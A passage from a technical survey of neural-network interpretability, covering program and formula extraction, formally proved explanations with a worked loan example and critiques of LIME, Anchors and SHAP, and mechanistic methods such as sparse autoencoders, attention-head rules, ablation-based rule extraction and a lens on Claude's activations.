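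MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, such as running totals and checks for repeated numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, solved 30 by writing code from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. The success rate is also inflated, because Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks did not learn perfectly. Some extractions failed because the clusters were too noisy. Others, such as finding the most frequent number, failed because the network stored a continuous quantity where MIPS needed separate values.

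### Transformers that convert into code

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use attention heads to copy information between positions in a text. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer before training so that it can be converted into Python afterwards. Each head reads specific named variables and writes its result to a new one, which keeps information separate. A head follows a table of matching rules, such as "at positions 1 and 2, look for a 1", and the layers between the heads act as lookup tables. During training the model can blend several options, but the algorithm gradually narrows these to one.

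These programs scored above 99% on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing short sequences, but only 76% on ranking symbols by frequency. Friedman and colleagues also trained one to find names of people, places and organisations in news sentences. On a combined measure of missed names and false alarms, it scored 76.1, against 70.5 for a standard transformer of comparable size. Its code makes the label "location" more likely for a word that follows words such as "at". However, the programs were far less accurate than standard transformers on longer sequences with larger vocabularies, with a gap of over 50% in the hardest setting.

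The sorting program was about 300 lines long, not counting a table of weights. Part of it consisted of rough rules, such as raising the score for 1 in the first positions if the input contains a 1. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest reading a large one as many small functions rather than as a single algorithm.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that the usual scores overstate how well these programs work because they count individual output symbols. A program for addition got 75% of symbols right but only 2.7% of whole answers. Converting a model into a program can also reduce its accuracy. One partly trained addition model was right on 90.5% of whole answers while it could still blend options, but the program extracted from it got all the digits right only 14.2%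 of the time.

Another program counted how often each number appeared in a sequence, and made no errors on its test set. Verification software found that it failed on a sequence of seven 4s, answering "six" in every position. The cause was visible in the code, which counted to seven correctly but left "seven" out of its list of possible outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible sequences of up to seven numbers, where each number could take one of six values.

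The code was less helpful for ranking numbers by frequency. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have returned 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. It counted the 4s correctly but made an error in the last step, which multiplies the counts by learned weights and adds the results. For second place, the count of 4s lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 points and the score for 4 by only 1.4. Lee and colleagues could trace this mistake but did not recover the program's overall method of ranking. The rest of the program is readable, but the weights in the last step have no individual meanings.

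### Formulas from the parts of a graph network

Symbolic regression searches combinations of operations such as addition, division and powers for a formula that fits data. The number of candidate formulas grows so fast with the number of inputs that the search is usually impractical for complex systems. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) makes the search manageable by fitting formulas to separate parts of a trained network. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while two separate searches cover two billion formulas in total.

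"Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases" used a graph network, whose structure resembles Newtonian mechanics. One part computes a "message" for each pair of particles, the network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part turns the total into an acceleration, so the messages can play the role of forces. Standard training spread the information over a hundred numbers per message, and these had almost no relation to the true forces. Adding a penalty that pushed most of those numbers towards zero often made the remaining ones match the forces closely. The penalty failed for charged particles, where directly limiting how many numbers each message contained worked better.

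For particles joined by springs, symbolic regression on the main number in the message gave, after rounding,

(0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*),

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and *r* is the direct distance. The true horizontal force is proportional to Δ*x*(1 − 1/*r*) and the vertical one to Δ*y*(1 − 1/*r*), so the network had learned the correct law but mixed the two directions, much as the mixed loan unit combines facts about an applicant. The method also recovered an inverse-square law and a force that switches off at short distances, though it did not succeed in every case.

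The last problem was to predict how much denser than average matter is around a clump of dark matter in a simulated universe, and nobody knew the correct formula. The extracted formula adds up the masses of neighbouring clumps, giving less weight to distant ones, and adjusts for the clump's own mass. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

To test the formula beyond the training data, Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of clumps and repeated the whole procedure. The search produced a formula of the same form.

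| Average error | Network | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clumps used in training | 0.063 | 0.081 |
| Denser clumps, not used in training | 0.142 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on clumps like those in the training data, but much more accurate on denser, unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that the formula captures something real about the simulation, though it comes from a single test on a single simulation. The errors on the denser clumps also imply that the two predictions differ there by at least 0.05 on average. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what the network does outside its training data, which is a reason not to use it as an explanation of the network. The disagreement is an advantage for Cranmer and colleagues' purpose, which was to find a law of nature.

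### Reach and scale

Each kind of description supports different claims about cases outside the training data.

| Description | What it can establish beyond the training data | Largest model on which it has worked in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton (L\*) | Individual errors in the network; properties of the automaton for sequences of any length | Two-layer recurrent networks with a hidden size of 500 |
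| Tree policy (VIPER) | Proofs about the tree, such as never losing simplified Pong | A network that plays Atari Pong from images |
| Program (MIPS) | Proof that a program is correct for inputs of any length | Recurrent networks with at most 81 numbers in the state |
| Transformer Program | Correctness on every input up to a fixed length | Transformers with three layers of eight attention heads |
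| Formula | More accurate predictions in unfamiliar conditions, without proof | A graph network with 500 hidden units |

The proofs about the automaton, tree or program apply to the original network only if someone also shows that the two always agree. Where the symbolic version performs as well as the network, the simplest solution is to use it instead. L\* found no adequate replacement for the email network, but it did find real errors, which the researchers confirmed by running the network on each counterexample.

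All of these models are much smaller than a large language model, and the researchers already knew the answers to most of the tasks. Stan and colleagues found that rules and trees remain the most common symbolic explanations in the deep learning research they reviewed, but that logic and programs are becoming more common in work on language and planning.

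## The case for explanations that are proved correct

A lender can keep its network, instead of replacing it with an extracted tree or program, and ask for a proof about one of the network's decisions. Joao Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Adnan Darwiche and their colleagues developed such "formal" explanations. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) argues that high-stakes uses need them because the popular methods offer no guarantees. He cites an explanation of a declined loan application that was equally consistent with an approved application.

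A formal explanation is a theorem that the model's output stays the same as long as certain inputs keep their values. The theorem can be true even if the model is bad. If the pneumonia network of the 1990s had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, a formal explanation could have revealed this, but it would have given doctors no reason to believe that asthma does lower the risk.

### Why this output, and why not another

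Let κ be the model, *v* an applicant's actual inputs and *c* = κ(*v*) the output she received. A set *X* of input variables is sufficient if, for every possible input *x*,

(*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*) → κ(*x*) = *c*.

In words, if the variables in *X* keep her values, the output is *c* whatever values the other variables take. An abductive explanation, which answers the question "why this output?", is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any variable is removed.

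A contrastive explanation answers "why not another output?" It is a minimal set *Y* of variables for which some possible input *x* satisfies

(*xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* outside *Y*) and κ(*x*) ≠ *c*.

Changing only the variables in *Y* can therefore change the output. A counterfactual explanation also gives the new values, but with yes/no inputs the two are equivalent.

An applicant with an adequate income, a clean record and no guarantor has a sum of 2.0, and the loan unit approves her. If her income and record stay the same, gaining a guarantor would raise the sum to 4.3, so the unit approves her either way. If only one of the two stays fixed, the sum can fall to 0.9 or 1.1. Her only abductive explanation is therefore {income, no default}. Losing either advantage would lead to a refusal, so her contrastive explanations are {income} and {no default}. The missing guarantor appears in neither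 kind of explanation, because gaining one could only raise her sum.

| Applicant | Output | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no default, no guarantor | approve | {income, no default} | {income}, {no default} |
| Income, default, no guarantor | refuse | {default, no guarantor} | {default}, {no guarantor} |
| Income, no default, guarantor | approve | {income, no default}, {guarantor} | {income, guarantor}, {no default, guarantor} |

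The second row is the applicant with the faulty default record. Contrastive explanations, like counterfactuals, let the lender mention only the guarantor. Her only abductive explanation includes the default record, so a lender who gives it has to mention the record.

### How the two kinds fit together

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. In the first row of the table, the contrastive explanations are {income} and {no default}, so a set must contain both income and the clean record to hit them, which gives the abductive explanation. In the third row, {guarantor} alone hits both contrastive explanations. The only other minimal hitting set combines income from one with the clean record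 from the other.

An abductive explanation must share at least one variable with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, someone could keep the first fixed while changing the second, and the output would have to both stay the same and change. Conversely, if a set includes at least one variable from every contrastive explanation, the variables outside it don't contain a complete one. No change to those variables can alter the output, so the set is sufficient. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the result to earlier work on diagnosing faulty systems, where the task is to find which components could account for a failure.

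The duality lets software list all the explanations of a decision. An auditor could use this list to check whether a lender discloses only the convenient ones, but a model with many inputs may have far too many explanations to list.

### One question to the solver for each input

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, find an abductive explanation by deletion. They start with all the inputs fixed and release them one at a time. After each release, a solver (software that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution) looks for an input that fits the remaining values but gets a different output. For the applicant in the first row, the steps are:

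1. Release income. The solver finds a refused applicant with a clean record, no guarantor and an inadequate income (sum 1.1), so income goes back.
2. Release the default record. The solver finds a refused applicant with an adequate income, no guarantor and a past default (0.9), so the clean record goes back.
3. Release the guarantor. No applicant with an adequate income and a clean record is ever refused, so the guarantor stays out.

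One pass is enough because releasing more inputs never makes the output harder to change, so an input that was necessary at one step remains necessary later. The explanation found depends on the order in which inputs are released. For the applicant with all three advantages, releasing the guarantor first gives {income, no default}, while releasing it last gives {guarantor}. Deletion finds an explanation from which no variable can be removed, but a different explanation may be shorter. Finding the shortest is much harder and can take exponentially many calls to the solver.

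The solver needs the model written as constraints. Many networks use neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write the sum as *y* − *s*, where *y* is the output, neither number is negative, and a yes/no switch forces one of them to be 0. A sum of 3 gives *y* = 3 and *s* = 0, and a sum of −3 gives *y* = 0 and *s* = 3. The solver can then rule out whole ranges of inputs without trying them one by one. But every neuron adds a switch, so the number of possible switch settings grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

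### Testing Anchors, LIME and SHAP against the logic

The same solver can check an explanation from another source. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) gives the example of a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors gives the reason as no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model doesn't use hair or teeth at all. A correct explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail.

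The researchers then trained larger models on five data sets. The models were boosted trees, which add up scores from many small decision trees. Ignatiev's *Towards Trustable Explainable AI* reports the results for all three popular methods. The table shows the share of explanations for which the solver found a counterexample.

| Data | LIME | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in a census | 61.3% | 80.5% | 70.7% |
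| Lending Club loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 17.0% |
| Reoffending in North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 60.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 63.0% |

This test is harsh because a single counterexample anywhere among the possible inputs counts as a failure, while Anchors is only meant to produce rules that hold with high probability. The experiment also treated LIME's few highest-scoring inputs as if they determined the output, which LIME doesn't guarantee, taking as many as a known correct explanation contained. The figures show that people shouldn't treat these explanations as guarantees, but not that most of the explanations are useless.

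Much of the failure comes from explanations that are too short. On the German credit data, Anchors used 2.2 conditions on average, while the corrected explanations needed 9.0 of the 21 inputs. On the Lending Club data, where Anchors did well, correct explanations needed only 1.4 inputs.

A second experiment is fairer to Anchors because it tests the precision that Anchors estimates for its own explanations. Ignatiev took explanations that Anchors estimated to have a precision of about 0.99, all for simplified neural networks, and used a solver to estimate the share of matching inputs that really got the same output. This share averaged 0.67 on the census data, 0.75 on reoffending and 0.87 on Lending Club loans. Restricting the count to inputs near the original case raised these figures only to 0.81, 0.80 and 0.92. The solver's counts are approximate and could in theory be far off, but Ignatiev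 notes that they are much closer in practice than the theory guarantees. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) found a similar problem for a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s, where the precision of Anchors' explanations fell well short of the 0.95 target.

### Shapley values and irrelevant inputs

SHAP usually approximates Shapley values, so some of its mistakes might come from the approximation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that exact values can mislead too. It calls an input relevant to a decision if the input appears in at least one abductive explanation or, equivalently by the duality, in at least one contrastive explanation. The paper shows that irrelevant inputs can have nonzero Shapley values, that relevant inputs can have a value of zero, and that an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

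This can happen in the loan example. The missing guarantor is irrelevant to the approval in the first row. Suppose half of all applicants have an adequate income, half have a clean record and 80% have a guarantor, with the three independent of each other. This version of the Shapley value averages changes in the probability of approval, and treats unknown facts as random instead of counting them as a "no".

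Before anything is known about her, the probability that she gets the loan is 85%. Learning first that she has no guarantor lowers it to 25%, a change of −0.6. Learning this second lowers it from 90% to 50%, a change of −0.4, and learning it last changes nothing. Each position is equally likely, so the score for having no guarantor is the average, (−0.6 − 0.4 + 0)/3 = −0.33. Income and the clean record get 0.24 each. Having no guarantor therefore gets the largest score, ignoring the sign, even though it had no bearing on whether she got the loan.

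*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with this same defect, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the defect can occur in yes/no functions with any number of variables.

Defenders of Shapley values can point out that a missing guarantor does lower an applicant's chances when little else is known about her, and that the minus sign marks it as a disadvantage. *Explainability is NOT a Game* rejects the appeal to the sign, because an irrelevant input neither produces the output nor has any part in changing it. That argument is convincing if the applicant wants to know what secured her loan, but an engineer who wants to know what generally lowers applicants' chances may still find the score of −0.33 informative. It is also unclear how often irrelevant inputs outrank relevant ones in practice, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*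 leaves this to further research.

### Which models the solvers can handle

The time needed to compute a formal explanation depends on the kind of model. For some kinds, it grows only polynomially with the model's size. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers (which combine evidence from each input as if the inputs were independent) and monotonic models, in which raising an input never lowers the output. The loan unit is monotonic, so we can test whether a set of facts guarantees approval by setting all the other facts to "no" and checking one sum.

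Decision trees are easy to explain in this way, and Marques-Silva argues that they need to be. One of his examples is a tree for noughts and crosses in which one path checks five squares. An X in both the bottom-right and top-right squares guarantees that path's output, whatever the other three contain. Anyone who reads the whole path as the explanation would think all five squares matter. The number of unnecessary tests on a path can grow without limit as the number of inputs grows, so the trees that lenders extract from networks may have the same problem.

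Even deciding whether a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) or a neural network ever gives a particular output is NP-complete. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers are often much faster on real examples. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023), explanations for a forest with 21,526 nodes took a fraction of a second to compute on average.

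Provably correct explanations of neural networks remain difficult to compute in practice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) cites Barceló and colleagues (2020) to show that they take a lot of computation for large networks. Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. With 9 to 32 inputs, an explanation usually took less than a second to compute. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as inputs, it took about 53 seconds, and the search for a shortest explanation never finished within an hour.

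*VeriX* (2022) made the problem easier by requiring the output to stay the same only under limited changes to the inputs outside the explanation, so the proof no longer covers large changes to them. It still makes one pass over the inputs, so its running time is the number of inputs times the time for one check. Even so, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the best possible explanations of this kind are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of non-linear units, unless there are few inputs. Because solvers sometimes can't decide whether a check holds, it proposes settling for the best explanation that a given solver can prove.

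Other recent methods simplify the network or the search:

- *Explaining, Fast and Slow* starts with a smaller, abstract version of the network, whose explanations also hold for the original but may be too long. It then restores detail in steps, and the explanations get shorter until one is minimal for the original network.
- *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) calculates the range of values each neuron can take. If a neuron's sum can never be negative, the solver doesn't need a switch for it.
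- Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use such ranges to discard many irrelevant inputs without testing them in any particular order. They claim that theirs is the first method to scale to large networks while also shortening explanations, and they measure how far the result could be from a truly minimal one.

The models described as "large" in this research are smaller than modern language models. Stan and colleagues still list scalable formal reasoning about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind current AI products, as an open problem.

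### Explanations too long to read

A proof doesn't make an explanation easy to understand. In the 2018 experiments, explanations kept on average 60% of the inputs on the small data sets and 64% of the pixels, about 500, on handwritten digits. Ignatiev and colleagues removed pixels in order from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the remaining pixels were mostly at the bottom of the image. They admit that these explanations are logically correct but give no reasonable hint of why the network classified an image as a 1 or a 3. When they started with the pixels furthest from the centre instead, they got explanations that they thought some people would find more reasonable.

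*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) works with networks that compare an image with stored examples, and builds its explanations from those comparisons instead of single pixels. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* addresses conditions that are narrower than necessary, such as "age is 41". It widens each condition as far as the proof allows, for example to "age is between 35 and 60".

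Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they give up certainty. They require only that

Pr(κ(*x*) = *c* | *xᵢ* = *vᵢ* for all *i* in *X*) ≥ δ,

where δ might be 0.95. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* limited its explanations of handwritten digits to 30 pixels, and the model still tended to keep its output with very high probability. This requirement is close to the one Anchors tries to meet, but the method calculates a lower bound on the probability from an explicit model of how the inputs are distributed. The bound is only as good as that model and, as with Anchors, an input that mattered can drop out of the explanation if few applicants differ on it.

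### Inputs that could never occur

Formal explanations can also be too long because the solver considers every combination of values, including impossible applicants like those TREPAN can generate. An explanation may need an extra condition to exclude them. The failure rates for Anchors, LIME and SHAP are open to the same criticism, since some of the solver's counterexamples may describe impossible applicants. Ignatiev accepts that his negative results assume an explanation should hold for all inputs, and points out that formal methods can also work with a restricted set of inputs.

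The lender would then give the solver constraints on which inputs are possible. Some hold by definition, for example that nobody has worked for longer than she has lived. Constraints drawn from patterns in past data are riskier. If the lender's records contain no defaults by people with an adequate income, the lender might add this as a constraint, and the solver could then prove that an adequate income guarantees approval. The applicant with the faulty default record has an adequate income, but the loan unit refuses her, and the proof doesn't cover her because the constraint rules out her combination of inputs.

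## The case for describing a network's internal parts

A proof that a decision can't change while certain facts stay fixed doesn't show how the network reached the decision. Neither does a rule fitted to inputs and outputs. For example, a rule about guarantors can agree with a lender's network on every application on file even if the network uses postcodes instead. Testing applicants who have a guarantor but live in a postcode the network rejects would reveal the mistake, but somebody has to think of trying them. A solver could find such cases without anyone suggesting them, but only if the network is small.

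Some researchers therefore use symbols to describe what happens between a network's input and its output. If part of the lender's network responds to certain postcodes, and the network's decisions change when researchers switch that part off, they have evidence about the mechanism itself. Much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computation that a trained network performs. It mostly serves engineers and auditors, because it requires access to the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

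### Names and formulas for single units

Early methods named the units of networks that classify images. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues published the best-known one, Network Dissection, in 2017. It needs a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show wheels, lamps, grass and many other things. The method finds the places where a unit is most active and compares them with the marked areas. For a unit *k* and a concept *c*, the score is

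IoU(*k*, *c*) = |*M*(*k*) ∩ *L*(*c*)| / |*M*(*k*) ∪ *L*(*c*)|,

where *M*(*k*) is the set of pixels where the unit is highly active and *L*(*c*) is the set of pixels marked with the concept, both across the whole collection. The score divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. Suppose a unit is highly active on 300 pixels, people have marked 400 pixels as wheels, and 200 pixels are in both sets. Then 500 pixels are in at least one set and the score is 200/500 = 0.4. A perfect match would score 1.

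Calling this a wheel unit ignores the 100 active pixels that don't show wheels. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed describing units with formulas instead of single names. Their search starts with the best single concepts and extends them with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose 90 of the 100 non-wheel pixels show clocks, and clocks take up 100 pixels in the whole collection. The formula "wheel OR clock" overlaps with the unit on 290 pixels out of 510, for a score of 0.57. If 150 of the marked wheel pixels belong to bicycles, and the unit never responds to bicycles, then "(wheel OR clock) AND NOT bicycle" scores 290/360, or 0.81.

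A long enough formula can fit almost any unit, even by coincidence, so Mu and Andreas limited the length of their formulas. They also used the formulas to predict which objects, pasted into an image, would make the network misclassify it. These predictions are better evidence than a high score because they test the formulas on images that weren't used to find them.

Network Dissection and its extension can only use concepts that someone has marked in the images. Pascal Hitzler, Abhilekha Dalal and colleagues avoid this limit with concept induction, which uses an ontology, a formal hierarchy of concepts. For example, a unit might respond to images labelled "trout" and "salmon" but not to images labelled "lizard". Trout and salmon are both classed as fish in the ontology, so a reasoning program can derive "fish" as a description of the unit even though no image has that label. The researchers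 then collect new images of fish and check whether the unit responds to them. The description depends on the images chosen for contrast, because if those had shown furniture instead of lizards, "animal" would have fitted just as well.

### Directions instead of units

A more basic difficulty is that many units have several unrelated meanings, which researchers call polysemanticity. The best name for the second number in the mixed version of the loan unit would be something like "clean record or guarantor". That name is accurate but doesn't show that a guarantor counts for about twice as much as a clean record.

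The separate facts can still be recovered. Adding the second and third numbers, subtracting the first and halving the result gives 1 for every applicant with a guarantor and 0 for everyone else. The concept "guarantor" corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the numbers, rather than to any single number.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a method for finding directions in a layer's activations that match concepts a person chooses. To study stripes, someone supplies pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, then a linear classifier is trained to distinguish the two sets using the activations in one layer. The direction the classifier uses to separate them becomes the vector for "stripes". TCAV then calculates, for each of a set of zebra pictures, whether a small step in that direction would raise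 the network's score for "zebra". If it would for 90 pictures out of 100, the result is 0.9.

TCAV can go wrong because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. The mixed loan unit is an example. The linear classifier that best separates applicants with and without an adequate income adds the first and third numbers and subtracts the second. A step in that direction raises the first and third numbers by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The loan unit's weights are −0.15, 1.25 and 1.05, so this step changes its sum by −0.15 − 1.25 + 1.05 = −0.35. TCAV would therefore report that an adequate income counts against every applicant. But gaining an adequate income raises the first and third numbers and leaves the second unchanged, which adds 0.9 to the sum.

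Sparse autoencoders keep these two directions apart, and nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few internal features at a time. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, write the decomposition, apart from a small error, as

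*x* = *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ(*x*)*d*ₙ.

Here *x* is the array of activations, *d*ⱼ is the direction that internal feature *j* adds to it, and *f*ⱼ(*x*), which is never negative, is how active the feature is. The autoencoder computes each *f*ⱼ(*x*) from *x* using a separate set of directions. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of the equation and penalises activity, so that only a few internal features are active for any one input.

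For the mixed loan unit, the ideal decomposition has three internal features. Income adds (1, 0, 1) to the three numbers, a clean record adds (1, 1, 0) and a guarantor adds (0, 1, 1). An applicant with an adequate income and a clean record has the numbers (2, 1, 1), the sum of the first two. In a language model, the autoencoder can have far more internal features than the array has numbers, because only a few are active at once. This kind of decomposition is the main reply to the objection that units have several meanings. But the autoencoder doesn't name the features it finds, and some may not match a human concept.

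### Descriptions written by another model

A language model has too many units or internal features for people to name by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work. They gave GPT-4 passages in which a GPT-2 neuron was highly active and asked it for a short description of what activated the neuron. A model given only this description then predicted how active the neuron would be on each word of other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

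A neuron's description can score highly and still miss a weaker second meaning. Suppose the description is "words for vehicles", the predicted activations for four words are 0, 0, 10 and 0, and the real activations are 0, 0, 8 and 2. The correlation is 0.97, even though the description doesn't explain the neuron's response to the fourth word. Most of the descriptions in the 2023 study scored poorly.

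Researchers have since applied the same approach to the internal features of sparse autoencoders. Friedman and colleagues object that it relies on reading examples, which is subjective and can mislead if the collection of texts is too uniform. In a collection of car reviews, for example, a feature that responds to anything with an engine would seem to respond only to cars. They propose deriving a description from the network's weights instead.

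### Rules for attention heads

An attention head divides its attention among the current word and the words before it, in shares that add up to 1, and collects information from each in proportion to its share. An internal feature of the head's output therefore becomes active when the current word directs attention to an earlier word that promotes it. Friedman and colleagues calculate two scores from the weights:

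attention score(*q*, *k*) = *d*_qᵀ *W*_Qᵀ *W*_K *d*_k

value score(*k*) = *d*_kᵀ *W*_Vᵀ *u*

Here *q* is an internal feature of the current word, *k* is an internal feature of an earlier word, and *u* is the output feature to be explained. The *W*s are tables of weights that the head has learned. The attention score measures how strongly *q* draws attention to words with *k*, and the value score measures how much those words promote *u*.

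If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, so called because it skips the words in between. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, one output feature activates at "then" when "If" came earlier. "If" has a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132 with "then", and the rule is written "[If] … [then] → *u*". For a more varied output feature, the description joins several such rules with OR. One list covers contexts related to cars, such as "vehicle" followed later by "cruise".

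An absence rule arises when a word draws attention away from the one that promotes an output feature, but doesn't promote the feature itself. One output feature normally becomes active at "com" near the end of a web address, because "com" directs attention to "://", which has a value score of 0.119. "Twitter" attracts more attention from "com" than "://" does (0.097 against 0.079), but has a value score of −0.007. If "twitter" took 60% of the attention and "://" the rest, the contribution to the output feature would fall from 0.119 to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.6 × 0.007 = 0.043. The full description is roughly "web addresses, except those containing 'twitter'". Someone who read only the passages with the highest activations would probably miss the exception, because those passages don't contain "twitter".

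A counting rule depends on how many times a word appears. For example, one output feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few such rules.

The autoencoder for the head's inputs has 24,576 internal features, which form about 604 million pairs, so extracting the rules requires shortcuts. The method keeps the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-word features with the highest attention scores. It ranks the resulting 10,000 pairs by multiplying each pair's two scores, or by estimating from a little training data how much each pair affects the output feature.

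For most output features, around 100 skip-gram rules give a good description. The fit is worse in later layers, which also need more rules. The paper's figures for the share of output features with an absence rule range from over a quarter to a majority, but such rules clearly become more common in later layers. To check that the distracting words suppress the output feature, the researchers added them to the start of passages. The feature's activity fell further with each extra copy.

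These results come from an easy test. For each output feature, the researchers compared the passages where it was most active with random passages where it was inactive. Random passages seldom resemble the active ones, so the test rarely detects a rule that applies too widely. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. A list of 100 rules for one internal feature is also long, since they trained an autoencoder for every head, each with 2,048 internal features.

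The rules also cover only part of the computation. Rules for the first layer refer to actual words in the text, but rules for later layers refer to internal features that need descriptions of their own. The method ignores the layers between the attention layers, and its rules don't explain what the model does once an output feature is active.

### Rules for parts that change the answer

Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, start from the model's answers instead. Their method, MechaRule, looks for single activations that the answers depend on, and attaches a rule to each. The test is ablation, which means replacing an activation with its average value and running the model again. It works in four steps:

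1. A language model compares prompts that the studied model gets right and wrong, and proposes yes/no tests such as "the first number is divisible by 3". A program combines the tests into rules that predict success.
2. A quick estimate based on gradients shortlists the activations that might matter.
3. The method replaces a whole group of activations at once. If hardly any answers change, it discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group in two and tests each half.
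4. For each activation that remains, a program looks for a rule that predicts which answers change when the method replaces that activation alone.

If only one of 1,024 activations matters, splitting groups lets the method find it in about 20 tests instead of 1,024. But the method can miss an activation whose effect disappears when others in its group change too.

Sovrano and colleagues tested three open models with up to 7 billion parameters on arithmetic and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers. They looked for activations that, when replaced, change at least a fifth of the answers, either among prompts that match a rule attached to the activation or among those that don't. They found 1,749 across the six combinations of model and task. For 399 of these, the rule predicted well which unseen prompts would be affected (a correlation of at least 0.70,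 where 1 is perfect). The rest, more than three-quarters, have a known effect but no reliable rule.

Where it was feasible, the researchers checked MechaRule by testing every shortlisted activation individually. MechaRule had found 129 of the 133 activations with the strongest effects, using about 2% as many tests, but only 791 of all 1,198 with effects. It was worst at finding activations whose replacement corrects a mistake, and found 11 of 168 of these in the largest model's arithmetic.

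The paper reports that ablating the activations it found "eliminates" between 97.6% and 100% of correct sums and successful jailbreaks. A prompt counts as eliminated if replacing any one of the activations changes the outcome, so the figure doesn't mean that a single activation controls nearly all the answers, or that a few of them explain how the model adds. One of the models got only 2% of the sums right before any ablation.

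Starting from the real initial rules led to 399 good final rules, while starting from deliberately scrambled ones led to 124. Grouping the prompts by how the model represents them internally, without any rules, led to 342. The initial rules help to find the right activations, but most of the benefit seems available without them.

MechaRule also shows that different tests can locate the important activations in different layers. In the largest model's arithmetic, the gradient-based estimate put 37 of its top 50 activations in layer 27 and none in layers 3 and 4. When the researchers ablated activations instead, 42 of the 50 strongest effects were in layers 3 and 4. An engineer who relied on the gradients would have searched the wrong part of the network. Ablation can show that the model needs an activation, but not that the activation is enough to produce the answer. Replacing an activation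 with an average may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

### Words a language model is disposed to say

The largest models researchers have studied this way are commercial. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examined several versions of Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their method labels activations with words from the model's own vocabulary.

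For each position in a text, a transformer keeps an array of numbers that every layer can read and add to. After the last layer, a fixed table *W* converts the array into a score for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The "Jacobian lens" estimates what an array *h* from an earlier layer inclines the model to say, now or later in the text. It first calculates

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

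over 1,000 prompts. Each entry of *J* is the average amount by which a small change to one number in *h* changes one number after the last layer, relative to the size of the first change. Multiplying *h* by *J* and then by *W*, with some rescaling, gives a score for every token, and the tokens with the highest scores become the labels. Because *J* is an average over many texts, it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say.

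One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

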